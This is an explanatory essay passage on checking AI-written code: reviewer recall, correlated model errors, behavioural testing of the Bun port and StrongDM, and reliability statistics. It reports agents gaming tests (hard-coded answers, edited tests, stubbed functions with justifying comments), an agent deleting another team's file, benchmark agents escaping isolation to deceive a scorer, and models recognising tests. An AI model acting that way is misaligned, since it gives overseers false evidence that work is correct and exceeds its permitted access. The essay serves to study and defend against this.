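A reviewer can also write useful comments while missing most faults. In the test by Pereira and colleagues, Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1 percent of the known faults, although 78 percent of its comments were useful. A team that looked only at how developers received those comments would rate the tool highly.

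At these recall rates, a review with no comments is weak evidence that a change is sound. Suppose one change in five contains a serious fault, and the reviewer flags a third of the faulty changes and a tenth of the sound ones. Of 1,000 changes, 133 faulty and 720 sound ones would pass, so an unflagged change would still have about a 16 percent chance of containing a serious fault, down from 20 percent before review. Trębacz and colleagues warn their users against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

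### Is checking cheaper than writing?

AI reviewers could keep up with AI-written code more easily if checking a change took less computation than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that it often does, because writing a correct change may require a broad search, while refuting an incorrect one takes a single counterexample. For example, one list of negative numbers refutes `largest`.

The test used faults that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, and varied how much computation the newer reviewer could use. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. This supports a limited version of the claim, because a similar model had already found every fault in the test, so the test could not measure how much computation it would take to find others. A counterexample proves that a change is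 faulty, but a reviewer that finds none may not have searched long enough. In Dong's test, the eighth reading of the same code still raised recall by almost two percentage points.

When Trębacz and colleagues cut the review budget, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. They suggest that the two may differ in how hard they are to check. Perhaps a coding model has already avoided the faults it can spot quickly, and a similar model needs longer to find the rest. If so, low-budget review would save less as AI writes more of the code.

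In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own drafts and each other's. Subtracting the cost of the draft from the reported total shows that a review pass cost 0.64 to 1.33 times as much as writing the draft. The reviewer had to return a complete program, so a review that only points out faults could be cheaper.

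Claude's review raised the share of Codex's programs that passed from 71.6 to 89.7 percent, at a total cost of 44 cents per problem. When Claude wrote the programs alone, 91.4 percent passed, at 23 cents per problem. For these problems, it would have been better to have the stronger model write the program than correct the weaker model's. Codex's review of Claude's drafts fixed 3 programs and broke 13.

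### Correlated failure

A second check is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47 percent of surveyed engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, a code review vendor, sponsored the survey.

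Correlated failure means that two checks miss the same fault more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share q of all faults. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, so that each reviewer's results have a mean of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The covariance is the share of faults that both miss minus q², and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

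share that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2² = 4 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12 percent. Out of 1,000 faults, the first reviewer misses 200. The second catches 80 of those and lets 120 through, while an independent reviewer would catch 160 and let 40 through.

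Reviewers who never communicate can still produce this pattern. Suppose a third of the faults are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 60 percent of those but catches all the others. Suppose also that their errors on the hard faults are independent. Each reviewer then misses 20 percent of all faults, and both miss the same 36 percent of the hard ones, or 12 percent of all faults.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested for such correlation among human programmers. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to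 pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry rather than to the specification.

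Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly enough that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but only for the one problem they tested, and they did not claim that multiple versions are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs; if the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many agents made the same mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

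Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that at least two of the three programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that across 12 models and 224 problems, voting among generated programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, it achieved less than 30 percent. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, where extra checks would be most valuable.

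Models also share errors when they judge or answer questions instead of writing code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

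Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. The average of k equally correlated votes has 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the variance of the average of k independent ones, so k votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. That makes the nine worth about 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no number of additional models could raise the total above 2.6. These were not code reviews, so the figure may not carry over, but it is a reason not to count five approving models as five opinions.

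### Making the checks more independent

The simplest remedy is to have the same model review the code in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. This should stop the model from repeating its earlier reasoning, but the measured benefit is small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. On a combined measure of precision and recall, reviews in a new session scored 28.6 percent and reviews in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

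Some models can catch their own mistakes. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old code and then judged whether they had preserved its behaviour. Overall, they approved 31.7 percent of their own behaviour-changing errors, but five models approved almost none and five approved between 20 and 100 percent. A team can measure its own model's rate before relying on self-review.

There is better evidence for using a reviewer from a different model family. Song found that one fresh review by the writer's model plus one by a different model caught 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two fresh reviews by the writer's model. The mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come as much from the outside model's ability as from its being different. Song also excluded one run because its records might not have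 been genuine model output, and the raw output for the remaining same-model reviews is missing, so the result needs repeating.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models mostly found the same bugs, and on 19 of 150 changes none of them found anything. In Dong's test, pooling 20 readings from three groups of models raised recall to 48.2 percent but also flagged 36 percent of correct functions. It also matters which model drafts and which reviews, since Codex's reviews of Claude's drafts were harmful. Changing the prompt seems to do little, at least for writing code. Nogueira and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

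The most promising remedy is to combine different kinds of evidence. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models trained on similar data will tend to miss the same faults, and that a deterministic check against a specification does not share this tendency. Dong's experiments on scientific data offer some direct support. A program that checked datasets against their documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, an AI reviewer flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Both missed the remaining 28, close to the 26 or so expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was about 0.07, far below the 0.39 that Kohli measured between models, though on a different task.

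Dong also tested reports of scientific results. A program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own records. It caught none of the 25 in which someone had put the same error in the report, the results file and the log, because there was no mismatch to find. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases.

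## Testing behaviour without reading the code

Testers can run a program without understanding its code, and doing so gives evidence that reading the code cannot. A tester who gives the `largest` function the list 3, 7 and 2 expects 7 back, whether the function is six lines of Python or a file of neural-network weights. Computers can run millions of such tests. Judging the results is harder because it requires a test oracle, a way to decide whether each result is right.

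Testers need a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, called an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. For example, nobody can check by eye that a program has found the largest of ten million numbers, and checking with a second program requires knowing that the second program is right. Testers usually check something less than the full answer, such as whether the result has a certain property, whether it matches an older version's result, or whether the program ran without crashing. These weaker oracles can cover far more inputs, but they miss more kinds of fault.

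### Testing without known answers

In property-based testing, a computer generates the inputs and checks a general statement about every result. For `largest`, the two halves of the postcondition will do:

```
for _ in range(1000):
    length = randint(1, 10)
    numbers = [randint(-100, 100) for _ in range(length)]
    r = largest(numbers)
    assert r in numbers
    assert all(x <= r for x in numbers)
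```

An `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false. The faulty version of the function, which starts `best` at 0, fails when every number in the list is negative. That happens in about one list in ten here, so the test would find the fault almost at once. If every list had 100 numbers, the test would practically never find it, because the chance that all are negative is less than one in 10^30. The property also has to be complete. A function that always returned 1,000 would satisfy the last line, and one that returned the first number in the list would satisfy the line before it.

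Fuzzing means sending a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs, usually checking only that it does not crash, hang or corrupt its memory. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves the inputs that reach new parts of the code and makes further changes to those:

```
while True:
    data = mutate(choice(saved))
    result = run_parser(data)
    if result.crashed:
        report(data)
    elif result.reached_new_code:
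        saved.append(data)
```

Fuzzing would never find the fault in `largest`, because the function returns a wrong answer, 0, without crashing. It would soon find that the repaired version crashes on an empty list, because it starts with the list's first number.

Differential testing gives two programs the same input and compares the results. When a team rewrites old software, the old version is a ready-made oracle:

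```
assert new_largest(numbers) == old_largest(numbers)
```

Testers can compare a new version's output with the old version's without specifying the right answer, but this comparison also preserves old mistakes. If the old version wrongly starts `best` at 0, a new version that corrects the mistake will fail the test, while one that copies it will pass.

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and reruns the tests to see whether any of them fail. Suppose the repaired `largest` has a single test, which expects 7 from the list 3, 7 and 2:

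| Planted change | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `n > best` becomes `n < best` | 2 | The test catches this fault |
| `best = numbers[0]` becomes `best = 0` | 7 | The tests need a list of negative numbers |
| `n > best` becomes `n >= best` | 7 | Nothing, because the answer is the same for every list |

Changes like the one in the last row make mutation testing laborious. No test can catch them, so someone has to work out which surviving changes are harmless.

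Coding agents make all these techniques easier to apply, but developers don't necessarily use them well. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu observes that software quality seems to be getting worse, even though developers can reach a given standard more easily than ever by having agents test effectively. Naming a technique in the prompt may not be enough. Luu predicted that agents told to use test-driven development, which means writing tests before code, would do relatively badly, but was only 55 percent confident, partly because the agents might not follow the method at all.

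### The Bun port

Bun's move from Zig to Rust suited behavioural testing unusually well, because the new version was supposed to do what the old one did. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains that the project's tests are written in TypeScript and run against Bun from the outside, so the same tests could check both versions. On Debian Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million individual checks. Some look for memory leaks, and others start around 10,000 processes or use up all the machine's network connections. Every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and Sumner checked that the tests were really running before merging the port.

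The port took only 11 days, which probably made the comparison easier because the original had little time to change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because the original keeps gaining features that the new version must then copy. A nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

In addition to the tests, two AI reviewers checked each piece of code, and Sumner read a lot of it side by side with the original. These checks mattered because the agents took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying the workarounds. The test suite would have exposed an empty function only if some test depended on it. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation,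 and the problem stopped within hours.

One test required Bun to reject a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Somebody then has to decide whether the old limit was a requirement or an accident, because the test doesn't show which.

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 regressions (things the port had broken) and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an `assert` always runs the expression inside it, while Rust removes everything inside a `debug_assert!` from release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained a step that live reloading needed, so the feature worked in the developers' debug builds but broke for some users. Another fault made Bun crash on certain text with an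 odd number of bytes.

Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit. This also exposed an off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

Sumner doesn't explain how the team found each regression, but it has fuzzed all of Bun's parsers around the clock since the merge. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed. The team has also acted on 11 rounds of AI security review. Some of the faults these checks found may also have been in the Zig version.

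Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only the faults people had noticed, and the Rust version was still a preview in July. It already had real users, since Anthropic's Claude Code had run on it from 17 June. Willison (2026) supported this by finding the unreleased version number in an installed copy. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and so has an interest in the port looking successful.

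The new version also fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. That release probably passed the same test suite, in which case the suite's 1.39 million checks missed at least 128 bugs.

### StrongDM's software factory

New software has no earlier version to check its behaviour against. StrongDM, whose software manages people's access to other services, tried to build new software without anyone reading the code. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's rules forbid humans to write or review code. Agents work from specifications and scenarios, running and revising the code until the results are good enough.

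StrongDM soon found ordinary tests too weak. Agents passed narrow tests with code that just returned `true`, and they could rewrite any test stored alongside the code. The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe a user doing a task from beginning to end. A scenario might follow a new employee who gains access to the finance team's documents and loses it on leaving the company. StrongDM often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, much as machine-learning researchers hold back some data from training to test a model on later.

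An AI model judges the results. StrongDM uses the term "satisfaction" for the fraction of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If 50 scenarios run 20 times each and the model approves 940 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 94 percent. A fraction suits StrongDM's products because many of them contain AI models and may behave differently on each run.

An average can hide a serious failure. If the departing employee kept access in every run and the other 49 scenarios always succeeded, satisfaction would be 98 percent. The judge can also inflate the score. If 80 percent of runs were really satisfactory, and the judge approved all of those and half of the rest, the score would be 90 percent.

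The scenarios call on other companies' services, but running thousands of them an hour on live accounts would exceed usage limits, and some failures would be dangerous to test. StrongDM's agents therefore built working copies, or "digital twins", of Okta (which manages employee logins), Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents built each twin from the service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, later added that the goal was full compatibility with the popular software libraries developers use to connect to the real services.

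Those libraries are a useful outside check because they already work with the real services, but they can't reveal every difference between a service and its copy. If the real Okta took a minute to withdraw someone's access and the copy did it instantly, StrongDM's software could pass every scenario and still leave a former employee with access to confidential files for a minute.

The published evidence shows that this method can produce working software, but not how reliable that software is. Willison visited in October 2025, when the three-person team was three months old, and saw working twins and many simulated users running through scenarios. The team has also released a program of about 32,000 lines for storing AI conversations, which outsiders can inspect. But McCarthy doesn't report defect rates, outages, a comparison with reviewed code or even a satisfaction score. Cost may also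 limit who can copy the method. McCarthy suggests that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month by Willison's estimate.

### Passing tests without doing the task

The agents that returned `true` were doing what AI researchers call reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, defines this as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores well but is not the intended behaviour. Training rewards models for passing tests because passing tests usually means the code works. When it doesn't, training can reward the wrong thing. The crudest example is to return a constant:

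```
def largest(numbers):
    return 7
```

An agent can pass a test that expects 7 from the list 3, 7 and 2 by hard-coding the answer 7. It can also edit the test to expect whatever the code returns. A person who looks can spot both tricks quickly.

When an agent drops a requirement, the omission is harder to notice if no test covers it. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each requested value instead of looking it up.

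Stoica and colleagues distinguish two gaps that allow this. The requirement gap covers whatever people want but leave out of the written requirements. Here, nobody had written that the database must keep whatever users put in it. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real ones. Here, the test values were predictable, but real users store values that no formula can predict. Closing one gap need not close the other. Even with the requirement in writing, the program would have passed as long as the test values stayed predictable. A property-based test that stored random values and read them back would have caught the fault, but it would still miss a database that lost all its data on restart, unless the test included a restart.

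Users also report reward hacking and test tampering in everyday work. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the counts don't measure how often this behaviour happens.

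### How often agents cheat

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often agents cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of cheating on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averages it across the scenarios, and keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

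| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The differences among the top models are less certain than they look. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

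Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, so its rates don't directly measure the share of code changes that game their tests. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Even a rate of 0.8 percent would mean 80 cases of cheating a month if an organisation gave agents 10,000 tasks a month with similar temptations. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

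Cheating is difficult to count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to find cheats in its own tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. Asking the models is not much help. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them. This makes the count reliable for the planted shortcuts, but not for ones the designers never thought of.

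Cheating also depends on what agents are told and what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", although only 34 percent cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

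Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, tried to reproduce the effect by planting an approved test hack in a codebase and running Claude Code beside it 200 times. None of the runs copied or removed the hack. Mawer concludes that the danger comes from a team's rules for accepting work, not from the code already there. One developer's trial of one tool can't establish that, and Vaid's agents often copied cheats even when they were labelled as having failed. But Vaid's 33 percent does suggest that it is a bad idea to tell agents that passing the tests is enough.

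### Hidden, protected and separately written tests

Hiding some tests from the agent is a good defence against constants and special cases, because an agent cannot easily fit its code to inputs it has never seen. However, the agent may still be able to infer the answers from its test results. Suppose a hidden test has 20 yes-or-no questions, and the agent learns after each attempt how many it got right. By changing one answer at a time, it can work out all 20 in 20 attempts. StrongDM's agents revise their code until the scenarios succeed, so they presumably receive some information about failures. A team can reduce the problem by keeping a final set of tests that it runs only before a release, and replacing any test whose results the agent has seen.

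An agent may also solve a task using information that the task's designers did not intend it to have and that would not be available in real use. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. Hiding tests is therefore partly a security problem. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

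Protecting tests means storing them where the agent cannot change them. This stops an agent from rewriting the expected answer, but not from hard-coding it, as in the code that returns 7. The functions that the tests depend on need protection too. If a test calls a comparison function that the agent can edit, the agent can make every comparison succeed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes tasks in which agents can tamper with such functions. Running the tests from a clean copy on a separate machine prevents this. The drawback is that tests sometimes need to change, as with Bun's nesting limit, and a person or a trusted process then has to approve each change.

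Having a separate agent write the tests removes the easiest way to make them fit the code, but the tests can still repeat the code's faults if that agent works from the finished code. It may run the faulty `largest` on −5 and −2, get 0, and write a test that expects 0. That test would then fail when someone fixed the fault. An agent that works only from the specification avoids this mistake but may still misread an unclear sentence in the same way as the agent that wrote the code, much as AI authors and reviewers share blind spots.

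Mutation testing plants faults in existing code to check whether the separate agent's tests catch them. It would not have helped with Stoica's database, because the program stored nothing and so had no storage code in which to plant a fault.

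## What failure-free testing can prove

If a program passes every test in a realistic set that no agent has seen or altered, failures are probably uncommon in use. A short calculation gives a limit on how common they could be.

### The basic bound

If a program fails on each use with probability p, and the uses are independent, the probability that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)^n. A program with p = 1 in 10,000 would pass 1,000 tests about 90 percent of the time, so passing them is little evidence that a program fails less often than that. It would pass 30,000 tests only about 5 percent of the time.

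To find how many tests a given p requires, set the chance of passing them all by luck to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation 3/p works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 1 in 10,000, it gives 30,000, and the exact answer is 29,956. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 failure-free uses for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

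The 95 percent figure means that a program with a failure rate of p or worse would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It is not the probability that the program is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the tests. The bound applies only if there are no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, and fixing the fault creates a new program, so the count starts again.

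### Very high reliability

Civil aviation has long used a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years. But demonstrating that rate by testing would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

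Running many copies in parallel shortens the calendar time but not the total hours of testing. Ten thousand machines would need 34 years. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of one failure in ten billion hours and found that 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before one failed. They added that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. Copies of software alone are now cheap, and a million of them could finish the three billion hours in 125 days. However, they would be running in a simulated world, and they would have to receive different inputs because identical runs amount to one test.

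Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts, one of which is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as developers fix bugs. In data from an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent as developers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the reliability needed for flight control after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

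Another shortcut is to combine several moderately reliable versions by majority vote. If three versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on independence, but Butler and Finelli object that no feasible experiment could establish it for failures this rare. If the versions failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures.

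Systems that act rarely are an exception. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 36,000 chances to fail in an hour of flight. An emergency shutdown system may have to act only a few times in its life, and engineers can run test demands much closer together than real ones would occur. Bishop and colleagues describe the software protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. It was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Extensive statistical testing, done after the reactor was licensed, supported that figure with high confidence.

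### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. A weather station could run the faulty `largest` function on 30,000 days of summer temperatures without an error, then get a wrong answer on the first day that stayed below zero. Even if none of the 100 billion fuzzing runs on Bun had crashed, they would bound the crash rate only for inputs that users rarely send. The bound also doubles if the oracle detects only half of all failures.

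Tests are not independent when they are near-copies. If 30,000 tests consist of 300 groups of 100, and the program handles everything in a group the same way, they provide only as much evidence as 300 tests and support a bound of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) includes doubt about independence in the calculation, which makes the resulting claims safer.

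The third assumption is that the system stays the same, and coding agents make this particularly hard to satisfy. A team that releases a new version every day has one day to collect 30,000 failure-free uses before the count restarts. The team can rerun earlier tests quickly, but once agents have revised the code to pass those tests, they are no longer a fair sample of real use.

It seems wasteful to discard everything learned about the previous version, since most changes are harmless. The difficulty is that a bad change can do any amount of damage. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, suppose that an assessor knows the old version's failure probability, p_A, and has confidence c that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, its expected failure probability could be as high as

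1 − (1 − p_A)c.

With p_A = 1 in 10,000 and c = 99 percent, this is about 1 in 100, a hundred times worse than the old version. The reason is that the remaining 1 percent includes the possibility that the new version always fails. A few tests would rule that out, but not a version that fails once in 1,000 uses. Confidence also falls as changes accumulate. If each change has an independent 99 percent chance of doing no harm, the chance that 100 changes in a row are all harmless is 37 percent.

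Evidence gathered before a change can still count in part. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through a city's winter and will now drive there in summer. With 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same in this example, and the method does not yet cover updates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a constant failure rate may be a tolerable approximation if a separate, unchanging safety component prevents most accidents. Even then, a change to the main software may produce failures that the safety component can't handle.

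Random tests drawn from normal use do not show how often a program will fail under attack, because an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a program fails on one input in a trillion. Ordinary users will almost never meet that input, and 30,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovers it can send it every time, producing a failure rate of 100 percent. The bound applies only to inputs drawn at random from normal use, and running more random tests does not extend it to the worst input.

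The tests also prove little if the system can recognise them. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran their full pollution controls only when their software detected an emissions test. Such a system will almost certainly pass however badly it behaves elsewhere, so its passes do not help distinguish it from a good one. A trained model might learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. If it recognised 99 percent of 30,000 tests, only the other 300 would be informative, and the team would not know which ones they were.

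### What prior evidence adds

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. The design may be simple, a careful team may have built it, or someone may have proved part of it correct. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. It starts from a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and shifts probability towards the rates that make the observed results more likely.

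Few people can honestly specify a whole prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs that an assessor can defend. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, it takes the one that gives the worst answer. In a simple case from Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system has no dangerous faults, and the system then runs for a year without a dangerous failure. What is the chance that it gets through another year of similar use?

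If the system does have faults, let s be the probability that it survives a year anyway. The probability of surviving one year is 0.5 + 0.5s, and of surviving two is 0.5 + 0.5s². Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a second good year after a first:

(1 + s²) / (1 + s).

Nobody knows s, so the method takes the value that makes this fraction smallest. That value is about 0.41, and the fraction is then 0.83. The assessor can therefore claim at least an 83 percent chance of another good year, whatever the true value of s.

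The worst value of s lies in the middle rather than near 0 because, if s were close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, and a year without failure would nearly prove that there were no faults. Assuming that faulty systems fail quickly therefore leads to overconfidence after a few successes, even though the assumption sounds cautious.

The same calculation with other starting beliefs gives the following guaranteed minimums after one failure-free year:

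| Prior chance of no faults | Next year without failure | Next ten years without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

Every row has the same test evidence, and the differences between rows come mostly from the prior. Over longer periods, the guarantee falls back towards that prior. Bishop and colleagues' figures show the same dependence. An assessor who is 99 percent confident that a failure rate is below 0.0005 can claim an expected failure probability of only about 0.0105 before testing, but 0.00057 after 50 successes. Fifty successes alone would support a 95 percent bound of only about 6 percent. The tests rule out a very unreliable system, and the rest of the claim depends on the assessor's earlier confidence. More successes never bring the figure below 0.0005, because the assessor has not expressed any belief about lower rates. Littlewood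 and Strigini calculate that an observer who has watched a system run for a thousand hours can give it even odds of running for a million hours only if they put the odds at close to even beforehand.

So the prior needs evidence of its own, and there is often little of it. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11 in 12, far from the certainty that very high reliability requires. The calculation also assumes that the eleventh system comes from the same process as the others, which is doubtful if the team has since changed its coding model. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that the data needed to justify these priors are not widely available. A single dangerous failure also reduces the probability of no faults to zero, and the argument has to start again.

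### Ways round the limit

Large-scale simulation is the most obvious reply to the infeasibility results. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made far more testing feasible, but argue that the main doubt then moves from the number of tests to the test equipment and the oracle. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and 10 billion in simulation. Without a fatal accident, 20 million miles would support an upper bound of about 1.5 fatal accidents per 10 million miles. Ten billion would support a bound 500 times lower, but only if the simulator were faithful. If one real mile in a million contains something the simulator never produces, no number of simulated miles provides evidence about that mile.

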